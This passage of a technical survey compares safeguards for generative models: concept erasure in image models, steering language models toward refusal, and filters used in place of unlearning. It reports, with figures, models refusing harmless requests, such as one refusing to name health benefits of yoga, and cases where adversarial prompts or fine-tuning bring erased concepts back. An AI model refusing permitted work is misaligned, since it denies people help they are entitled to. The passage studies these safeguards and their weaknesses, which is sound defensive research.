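A provider may have to block hundreds of artists or public figures. In Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues' tests, erasing 100 artists with UCE had little effect on ordinary images, with FID going from 14.49 to 15.09 and the CLIP score from 31.32 to 30.08. Erasing 500 artists severely degraded them, with an FID of 72.40 and a CLIP score of 21.06.

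*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that UCE broke down after far fewer erasures, with an FID of 77.72 after erasing 100 artists. The difference in preserve lists probably explains the gap. The first team preserved the remaining 900 of 1,000 artists, while Lu and colleagues describe preserving only 100 names in a similar test with celebrities.

MACE, which stands for mass concept erasure, has three stages:

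1. **Clean the surrounding words.** A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the other words in "a photo of an airplane" carry traces of the airplane. A closed-form edit gives those words the keys and values they would have if the prompt were about something generic, such as the sky.
2. **Train one module per concept.** Each module is a small addition to the weights. Training takes 50 steps on eight generated images and weakens the link between the concept's name and the part of the picture that shows it.
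3. **Fuse the modules.** Another closed-form calculation finds a single set of weights that reproduces what each module does to its own concept.

The second stage concentrates on the later sampling steps. In the early steps, a portrait could still become almost anyone, so changing them for Bill Clinton would also affect Bill Murray. After MACE erased 100 celebrities, a recognition program identified them in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%. It still identified 100 other celebrities in 84.6% of their images, down from 93.9%. Without the focus on later steps, it identified the erased celebrities in 18.7% of images and the others in 61.8%.

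Lu and colleagues acknowledge that MACE's performance declined as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, which could be a problem when erasing thousands. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as computationally expensive and unsuitable for autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece, as a language model generates text. UCE works on any model with the right kind of cross-attention matrices.

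### When erasure is cheaper

If erasing a concept takes 1,000 GPU-seconds and guidance adds 1 GPU-second per image, both use the same GPU time at 1,000 images, and erasure uses less after that. At a million images a day, guidance would add 1 million GPU-seconds daily, equivalent to about 12 GPUs running continuously.

Based on measured times, erasing a concept can start saving time after fewer images. Kil and colleagues found that SAFREE added 6.1 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, the same GPU Gong and colleagues used to time ESD. At that rate, SAFREE's added time exceeds the time ESD takes to erase a concept after about 610 images, and exceeds RECE's within the first image.

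This calculation doesn't account for changes to the list of blocked concepts. If an artist asks a provider to block her style, or later withdraws the request, guidance needs only an updated list, while erasure needs a new edit or a stored copy of the model. Gandikota and colleagues published seven separate network files, one for nudity and one for each of six artists or artistic subjects. Offering every combination of those seven erasures would take 128 versions of the model, including the original. UCE could make each version in about a second, but the provider would still have to store and test them all. In the invented example, a provider that changes its list every week must generate more than 1,000 images a week for erasure to use less compute than guidance.

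*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an edited CLIP text encoder can be moved to other image models that rely on CLIP. Unlearning can also be combined with distillation, which trains a fast one-step generator to imitate a slower model. In *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix the generator's output with examples of the unwanted images and train the generator until the mixture matches what the slower model learned. If unwanted images made up 10% of the original data, the examples already supply that 10%, so the generator learns only the rest. They have tested this only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny images.

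### Damage to neighbouring concepts

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the ideal. This retraining was feasible for a small model. When asked for an airplane, the unwanted class, the retrained model generated something unrelated, and its other classes stayed intact. Several standard unlearning methods either still generated airplanes or damaged the other classes. SalUn aims to get closer to the results of retraining by changing only the weights that matter most for the unwanted data.

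In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence of side effects in Stable Diffusion. They erased concepts one at a time and tested synonyms and close neighbours, such as "kitten" and "tiger" after erasing "cat". The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested subject. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last two. AdvUnlearn is a fine-tuning method that trains against adversarial prompts.

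| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Artists similar to an erased one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |

UCE did the least damage but was the weakest at erasing. Receler erased objects best, but recognition of similar artists fell by two-thirds. Eleven people compared pictures of neighbouring concepts from the original and edited models. They tended to prefer the original model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion, even over UCE's.

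Protecting similar concepts only partly solved the problem. As Amara and colleagues added similar animals to the list of concepts to keep, images of those animals improved, but the model gradually started generating the erased cat again. They concluded that the methods weren't ready for real-world use.

### Released weights and returning concepts

Everyone who downloads an edited model gets the edit, whereas users can leave out a separate filter or guidance term. (Erasure does nothing about copies of the original model that are already public.)

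But users often fine-tune downloaded models, for example to draw a particular pet. *Erased but Recoverable* took models with the concept "gun" erased and fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning with one common method. SHACE is the paper's own erasure method.

| Method | Basic test | UnlearnDiff prompts | P4D prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
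| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% | 47% → 24% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% | 8% → 14% |
| SHACE without frozen heads | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% | 6% → 34% |
| SHACE with 30 random heads frozen | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% | 2% → 8% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 8% |

Guns mostly became easier to generate, although the new training didn't involve them. With ESD, the rate fell on the P4D prompts.

The paper traces the problem to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Some heads barely change during fine-tuning, and in an erased model their outputs tend to return towards the original model's. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads and erases the concept elsewhere in the model. But freezing 30 random heads limited the return of guns almost as well. Selecting stable heads mainly helped against the UnlearnDiff prompts, where SHACE already performed much better before fine-tuning.

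No existing weight edit, including SHACE, generally prevents someone from deliberately teaching the model the concept again, so Gandikota and colleagues' description of erasure as permanent is too strong. An edit is harder to remove than a filter, but a developer can't assume it will survive users' changes to the model.

### Adding guidance to an erased model

A company that runs its own model could use both approaches, adding negative guidance to suppress whatever remains of the concept after erasure. Combining them is difficult because negative guidance depends on the model's response to the concept's name, which erasure is meant to change.

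In the earlier example, ESD's target for the concept was 0.07 and the prediction without a prompt was 0.10, so the difference is now −0.03 instead of +0.03. Subtracting it adds 0.03, which pushes the image back towards the concept. With UCE, the word "nudity" acts like an empty prompt, so the difference is close to zero and subtracting it has little effect. With either method, the model may still draw nudity in response to other wording.

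In November 2025, Shin, Na and colleagues, in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested prompt-based guidance on models edited with DUO, a method that fine-tunes on pairs of unsafe and safe images. To make the guidance more effective, they replaced the words describing the concept with a text vector that was learned from harmful images and that the edited model still responds to. They added Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting to four versions of the model and tried 95 adversarial prompts for nudity. The first three columns of results give the share of images in which a detector found no nudity. The last two give similarity to the original model's images, where 1 means identical.

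| Strength of the DUO edit | Edit alone | With guidance by words | With guidance by learned vector | Similarity, edit alone | Similarity, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

On the light edit, guidance by words did not reduce the failures, while the learned vector cut them from 27 prompts to one. SAFREE with words made two of the four versions worse, lowering the strong edit from 92.6% to 84.2%. With the learned vector, SAFREE reached 96.8%.

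Steering with words did help when the edit had left the concept largely intact. On the lightest edit against violence, adding Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers with words, raised the success rate from 18.7% to 58.0%, and the learned vector raised it further, to 76.0%. On the strongest edit, Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the rate from 60.7% to 56.0%.

The learned vector changed the images more in every case, so some of the gain may come simply from stronger intervention. But the lightest edit with a learned vector blocked slightly more nudity than the strong edit alone (93.7% against 92.6%) and kept the images slightly closer to the originals (0.71 against 0.70). A provider might therefore do better with a light edit and a learned vector than with a strong edit alone.

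Learning the vector took about 15 minutes per model and required 77 harmful images for nudity and 150 for violence. A vector learned on one version also worked on the other three, so the process may not need to be repeated for each. The combination still requires Safe Latent Diffusion's third prediction at every step, so it loses the compute savings that made erasure attractive.

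## Steering a language model towards refusal: token scores and activation vectors

A safeguard can steer a language model while it generates text, even though the model has no noise prediction to adjust. The safeguard can change the scores of the candidate tokens or the activations from which the model computes those scores.

### Weighting tokens with a classifier

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the idea behind classifier guidance to text. Let $a$ mean that the finished text is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token, given that the text will turn out acceptable, is

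$$P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},a)\;\propto\;P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\;P(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

The language model supplies the first factor and a classifier supplies the second. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier estimates that the chance of an acceptable text is 0.1 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives new probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86.

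The classifier has to work on unfinished text, just as classifier guidance needs a classifier that works on half-noisy images. Yang and Klein train theirs on every prefix of each labelled example, giving each prefix the label of the whole text, so it learns to predict the label of the finished text. When they steered a model towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on their list of space words, but it made a listed word, "Earth", more likely later.

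They did not test the method on harmful content. Their hardest test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymed, scanned and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, never managed it. Fine-tuning raised its success rate to 21%. The classifier raised it to 44% and reduced grammatical quality about as much as fine-tuning did.

Scoring every candidate this way takes a lot of computation because each one makes a different text for the classifier to read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 300-token answer would need 30 million classifier scores. Yang and Klein score only the 200 most likely tokens at each position, which cuts this to 60,000. The other tokens were unlikely to be selected anyway, so ignoring them makes little difference unless they include all the acceptable ones.

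The formula also has no way to stop generation when every continuation is bad. The sampler still picks a token, because the formula only weights candidates relative to each other. Two tokens that each have a 1% chance of an acceptable ending keep the same relative probabilities as they would if each had a 90% chance.

### DIESEL: five candidates and a cutoff

Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, make the scoring cheaper and add a way to stop. They replace the trained classifier with an off-the-shelf sentence embedder, a small network that turns a text into a vector. It has 24 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model. The operator describes the unwanted concepts in ordinary words, such as "violence and violent crimes", and the embedder converts these descriptions to vectors once, in advance. For each new token, the method then does the following:

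1. Take the five most likely tokens.
2. Append each one to the response so far and embed the result.
3. Give each candidate a safety score $\gamma$, equal to 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any unwanted concept.
4. If even the best safety score is below a cutoff (0.6 in the main setting), stop and return a refusal.
5. Otherwise, choose the candidate with the highest value of $P+15\,d\,\gamma$, where $P$ is its original probability and $d$ is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores.

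Because of the factor $d$, the method mostly leaves the model's choice unchanged when the candidates are about equally safe. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and safety scores of 0.70 and 0.80, their totals are 1.65 and 1.60, so the first token ranks higher. If the first token's safety score is 0.65 instead, the totals are 2.06 and 2.20, and the second token ranks higher.

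On three chat models that already had refusal training, DIESEL reduced the success rate of one type of adversarial prompt from 93% to 22% on Llama 3, from 88% to 24% on Mistral and from 91% to 35% on Vicuna. None of the four other defences tested reduced it below 78%. Against another type, a simple filter for incoherent prompts let nothing through, while DIESEL let through 5% to 40%. In Ganon and colleagues' own results, DIESEL came third in one Llama 3 test and fourth in another, although they write that it came first or second in every case.

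DIESEL increased run time by 27% on Llama 3 and about doubled it on the other two models. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell by at most two points. This is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because short factual answers give it few chances to interfere. On one of the benchmarks, MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, Vicuna scored 24% with and without the safeguard. Guessing would give about the same score, so this result cannot show whether the safeguard reduces ability. The three benchmarks also do not show how often the cutoff stops a harmless answer.

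The embedder evaluates only the text so far, whereas Yang and Klein's classifier predicts how it will end. The method can therefore accept a token that looks harmless but leads to a harmful sentence, and it cannot remove that token later. Ganon and colleagues also expect problems with misinformation, since a false statement may sound much like a true one.

Coroi tested whether steering should always be on, using a toxicity classifier to score the 20 most likely tokens. One version lowered the probability of toxic candidates in proportion to their scores. It could affect the response to about 78% of prompts and brought the toxicity of responses 21% closer to what each user had previously accepted. Another version, which acted only when a candidate was more toxic than the user's usual limit, affected 13% of prompts and achieved a 15% improvement. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the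 original for all versions. Coroi warns that toxicity classifiers can give high scores to inoffensive text about people's identities, which steering would then suppress.

### Guidance without a classifier

The model can also supply the contrast itself, as in classifier-free guidance. Smirnov (2024), in *Classifier-free guidance in LLMs Safety*, runs a language model with two instructions, one telling it to withhold personal data and one telling it to share them. He combines the two predictions for each token:

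$$\log\tilde P=\log P_{\text{share}}+\gamma\,(\log P_{\text{withhold}}-\log P_{\text{share}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the guidance strength, and 1 means no guidance. On a Llama 3 model that Smirnov had already fine-tuned to protect personal data, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 cut the number of personal details in 50 test conversations from 12 to 1. The benchmark score did not change, but some of the text became garbled.

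The logarithms cause this problem. Suppose an odd token has a probability of 0.001 under the first instruction and 0.00001 under the second. At strength 3, the formula multiplies 0.00001 by $100^3$, which gives a weight of 10. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 under both instructions keeps a weight of 0.5, so the sampler picks the odd token 20 times as often. To fix this, Smirnov combines the probabilities directly instead of their logarithms. This fixed the garbled example, but the number of leaked details rose from 1 to 3. Like negative prompting for images, the method needs two predictions per step.

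### A direction for refusal

Activation steering works further upstream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, find a steering vector for refusal by running a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They do this at every layer and at each of the few formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. They then test the vectors on separate prompts and keep the one that controls refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. To induce refusal, they add this vector $r$ to the residual stream $h$ at the layer it came from, for every token, giving $h'=h+r$.

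Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average $(2,1)$ for harmful prompts and $(0,1)$ for harmless ones, the refusal direction is the difference, $(2,0)$. Adding it to a harmless prompt's activation of $(0,3)$ gives $(2,3)$. The first number now matches the harmful average, and the later layers respond as they would to a harmful request.

Arditi and colleagues added the vector to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on 100 harmless instructions. The models refused instructions they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, refused a request for three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This shows that the direction controls refusal. The method would be useless as a safeguard in this form because it makes the model refuse almost everything.

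The strength of the effect depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found large increases in refusals for Llama models, moderate ones for Qwen and smaller ones for Gemma. It also found separate directions for refusing unsafe requests and for refusing questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The choice of direction affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

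Other recent work questions whether a single direction is enough. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) argues that successfully steering a model along one direction does not prove that the direction gives reliable control, and cites earlier evidence of several independent refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. However, steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the choice of direction matters less to a provider than these differences suggest.

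Refusals are hard to count accurately. Arditi and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a similar phrase-matching counter against an independent judge on 160 responses and found that it caught only 46 of 80 refusals. It missed those that objected to the request without using a standard phrase. With very strong steering, the model's text collapsed into repetition, which the counter did not record as refusal.

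### What steering does to general ability

Another way to find a direction is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable topic or behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had refusal training. They found the features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, tested them one by one, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. To steer the model, they fixed that feature at a high value, 10 or 12, for every token.

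They measured refusals on WildGuard, which contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, and on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For example, one XSTest prompt asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | Harmless refused (WildGuard) | Harmless refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
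|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts but also two-thirds of WildGuard's harmless ones. Its score fell by almost half on MMLU and by more than half on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other.

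They also steered a feature related to philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. The model started discussing Western philosophy in answer to unrelated prompts, and its benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to an unusually high value, whatever its subject. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, with refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rising from 60% to 80% and MMLU falling from 68% to 59%. (Researchers have also used feature steering to suppress particular facts.)

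The plain safety instruction did surprisingly well in harder tests, where an attacker works towards a harmful answer over several turns. It reduced the average attack success rate from 56% to 29%, compared with 33% for the stronger steering, and barely lowered benchmark scores. However, the model refused over half the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Steering only when a condition is met

One way to avoid damaging harmless answers is to steer only on harmful requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering.

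The behaviour vector $v$ induces refusal. To find it, they pair 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical beginnings of a refusal or of a helpful answer, and take the direction in which the two groups' activations differ most. The condition vector $c$ represents the kind of prompt to refuse. For harmful prompts in general, they compute it from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests, covering 45 categories, and the same number of harmless ones. The rule is then

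$$h'=\begin{cases}h+\alpha v & \text{if the condition is met}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To check the condition, the method computes the cosine similarity between the activations $h$ and their projection onto $c$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. A search over the example prompts finds the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups, and whether harmful prompts fall above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the method checks the similarity at layer 7 and starts steering if it is below 0.048. Once a prompt triggers the condition, the method adds the behaviour vector at every subsequent step.

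Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The last two rows show models that rely on refusal training alone.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 76.2% | 2.0% |
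| Llama 2 13B, no steering | 88.4% | 3.0% |

This is much better than unconditional steering, but even Qwen's 2.2% would mean many wrongful refusals in a large service. The harmless prompts were also easy. They came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, so few would have been close to the boundary.

Operators can combine conditions into rules, for example to refuse anything that is hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This works better when the allowed subject is very different from the others. In an experiment, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

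### Do newer methods avoid the damage?

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matrix $\Delta$ that calculates a different steering vector for each prompt, $h'=h+\lambda\Delta h$, where $\lambda$ is the strength. $\Delta h$ is meant to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction $r$ for harmful ones.

To achieve the first aim, they collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the null space, the directions in which those activations have no component. They allow $\Delta$ to respond only to those directions, then use least squares to find the matrix that best maps harmful prompts to $r$ under that constraint. In the two-number example, suppose all harmless prompts have a first number of zero. A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero turns a harmful prompt at $(2,5)$ into the steering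 vector $(2,0)$, and a harmless one at $(0,5)$ into $(0,0)$. Real prompts don't separate this neatly, but Sheng and colleagues report that the method largely preserves general ability.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, October 2026), an independent comparison, reports less encouraging results. It collected 50 harmful prompts that each of four models had answered rather than refused. It then used another language model to write 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless "neighbours" of each prompt. Half of the neighbours kept the structure of the original request, and half reused its alarming words in a harmless question. The paper compared unconditional steering with conditional steering, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each prompt. The figures below are averages over Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

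| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 1.6% | none |
| Unconditional steering | 90.3% | 48.5% | −16.5 points |
| Conditional steering | 72.5% | 19.7% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.4% | −7.0 points |

All three newer methods do far less damage than unconditional steering, but each still does some. Conditional steering nearly preserves MMLU scores, probably because few exam questions trigger its condition. But it refuses about 20% of harmless neighbours, compared with 2% to 6% of everyday instructions in Lee and colleagues' test. AlphaSteer refuses the fewest harmless neighbours but lowers MMLU accuracy by more than 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma. Its matrix acts on every prompt, so it may disrupt answers to exam questions that are unlike the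 harmless prompts used to build it. Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods themselves and note that the results are sensitive to the settings.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between models. With the newer methods, Mistral refused only 4% to 9% of the harmless neighbours, while Llama refused 26% to 35%. A general benchmark is a poor check for over-refusal. On Llama, conditional steering lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised the refusal rate on harmless neighbours from 2.9% to 29.2%.

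*ALTSTEER* (2026) coordinates steering towards refusal with steering towards a constructive alternative. This might make a mistaken refusal less annoying, although the user still doesn't get the answer they asked for.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the numerical representation of the prompt's words without using a fixed direction. They try small changes, generate a response for each, score the responses with OpenAI's moderation tool, and move the representation in the direction that lowers the score. In tests on five models, this removed nearly all the responses that the tool had flagged, usually within two rounds. Because the same tool guided the changes and scored the results, some of the success may come from harmful responses that it fails to flag. Each round also requires several trial responses, so the method takes much more computation than adding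 a vector.

### Comparison with refusal training

Most chat models learn to refuse through fine-tuning, typically on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. This changes the weights but adds no computation when the model runs. Activation steering adds very little, since adding a vector takes almost no computation and checking a condition takes little more. Negative guidance for images clearly adds more computation than this.

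Steering is also quicker to set up and change. Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts, and Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat. A provider can add or remove a category of requests to refuse without retraining. In Lee and colleagues' test, Qwen 1.5 Chat with conditional steering had a slightly higher refusal rate than Llama 2 13B and slightly fewer false positives. However, the comparison favours steering, because the condition vector came from examples in the test's 45 harm categories, while Llama's developers may have trained it to refuse different things.

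Refusal training has its own problems. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that it will always leave gaps, because developers train on a finite set of examples and users can type anything. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that safety-trained models also tend to over-refuse, especially in defensive security work such as analysing malware. But the unsteered models refused only 1.6% of PatchBench's harmless neighbours. Refusal training had taught them a much finer distinction than any of the steering methods could make, although they had failed to refuse the harmful prompts in the test, which Canesse and colleagues had chosen for that reason.

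The two approaches are also not independent. Arditi and colleagues found their direction in models that had already learned to refuse, so steering may mostly strengthen a response the models learned in training. *Genesis Steering* (2026) therefore computes the steering vector from the model's own safety training examples, which improved steering on Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many developers don't publish those examples. In that case, the paper estimates which publicly available examples the model has seen, which works only if they include some of the real training data.

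Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the steering out, just as they can with the Stable Diffusion safety checker. A company that hosts its own model can combine steering with refusal training, as O'Brien and colleagues in effect did with Phi-3 Mini. It can also reserve steering for doubtful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a prompt classifier to decide when to switch it on.

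## Filtering as a substitute for unlearning in language models

Refusal training and steering make a language model decline whole kinds of request, but some demands concern particular data. A person may want a provider to delete her private details, or a publisher may object that a model can recite one of its novels. Retraining the model without the data would remove its influence, but this takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Unlearning methods usually aim for the same result by fine-tuning. Putting a filter around the unchanged model takes even less compute, and on some tests it works about as well as unlearning.

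### Filters compared with fine-tuning

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried simple prompts and filters on three standard tests of unlearning.

One test has 300 questions about the Harry Potter books, and GPT-4 grades how familiar with the series each answer seems. Thaker and colleagues put an instruction before every question telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score, a smaller reduction than from 20 steps of fine-tuning. The instruction worked better on larger models, and GPT-4 scored best by refusing to answer. But the instruction also cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7%.

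TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, so a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Testers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The one-line instruction had no effect here. Thaker and colleagues instead checked each finished answer with a filter and withheld it if it concerned a forgotten author. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and the second is the share of other questions it answered correctly.

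| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a list of names | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B with a list of names | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier on top | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Plain search for the names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

When given ten names to look for, the untrained Llama filter blocked nearly everything. Training a small classifier on top of it fixed most of the problem. The fine-tuning methods tested in the TOFU paper struggled to forget the chosen authors while retaining the rest, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The success of plain name search is weak evidence for filtering in general, because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, which is rarely true of private information in ordinary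 text.

The third test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. An output filter is useless here because the answer is a single letter. Thaker and colleagues had Llama 2 7B read the question instead and judge whether it would suit a general college exam. If Llama judged that it would not, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that WMDP's creators proposed. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the rest.

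| Accuracy | No safeguard | Input filter | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 47.5% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 37.4% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8% | 35.3% | 45.8% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 64.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU overall | 58.1% | 56.6% | 57.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed 84% of the model's advantage over guessing in hazardous biology, and the filter removed 42%. But RMU also lowered the model's score in ordinary virology almost to the level of guessing, while the filter barely changed scores in the neighbouring subjects. The filter separates expert questions from college-level ones, so it would probably also give wrong answers to a working biologist with a harmless question, which WMDP doesn't measure.

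### What an adversary can reach

Thaker and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on the adversary's access. If the adversary can only send prompts through an API and read the model's answers, a filter can protect the data as well as fine-tuning can. But an adversary who has the weights can run the model without the filter, and the model still contains the data.

A further argument is that a request to delete private data comes too late once a developer has released the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. On this view, unlearning private data is only worthwhile for models that stay on the provider's servers, where a filter is also an option. The argument doesn't apply to a developer who removes dangerous knowledge before the first release.

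The tests assume a curious user who asks plain questions and doesn't try to trick the system. Thaker and colleagues suspect that prompt-based safeguards are easier to defeat than fine-tuning, though they note that other researchers have extracted Harry Potter facts from fine-tuned models too. They also expect filters to become slower and less reliable as the list of deletions grows, which favours fine-tuning for a provider with many requests.

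### Hiding an answer and never having learned it

Suppose a user asks for the profession of an invented author's father. A model trained on all of TOFU gives the stored answer, civil engineer. A model trained without that author guesses that the father is a respected teacher. A filtered model replies "I'm not sure." The filter hides the answer completely, but the system doesn't behave like a model that was never trained on the author's data.

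Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *GUARD*. They assumed a perfect output filter, one that catches every answer about a forgotten author and flags nothing else. The table gives their results for Falcon3-7B with two authors to forget. Overlap is the share of the true answer that the reply reproduces, word for word and in order.

| System | Overlap with forgotten answers | Utility | Forget quality |
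|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the two authors | 0.379 | 0.665 | 1.0 |
| No safeguard | 0.861 | 0.664 | 0.0067 |
| Perfect output filter | 0 | 0.664 | 0.0000005 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.405 | 0.664 | 0.097 |
| GUARD | 0.312 | 0.664 | 0.054 |

The filter's unchanged utility follows from the assumption that it makes no mistakes, so it is not a finding. A model that never saw the authors (first row) still reproduces over a third of the true answers' wording, because it repeats words from the question and makes plausible guesses, so the filter's overlap of zero is not ideal.

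Forget quality is a statistical test of whether two models behave alike. It starts with a truth ratio for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R=\frac{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\tilde a_i\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a_i|}\right)^{1/n}}{P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}$$

Here $\hat a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $\tilde a_i$ are $n$ wrong answers, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, used to adjust probabilities so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. If two wrong answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.2. A model that gives the right answer an adjusted probability of 0.8 then has a ratio of 0.25. A model that was not trained on text about the author might give the right answer 0.25, for a ratio of 0.8.

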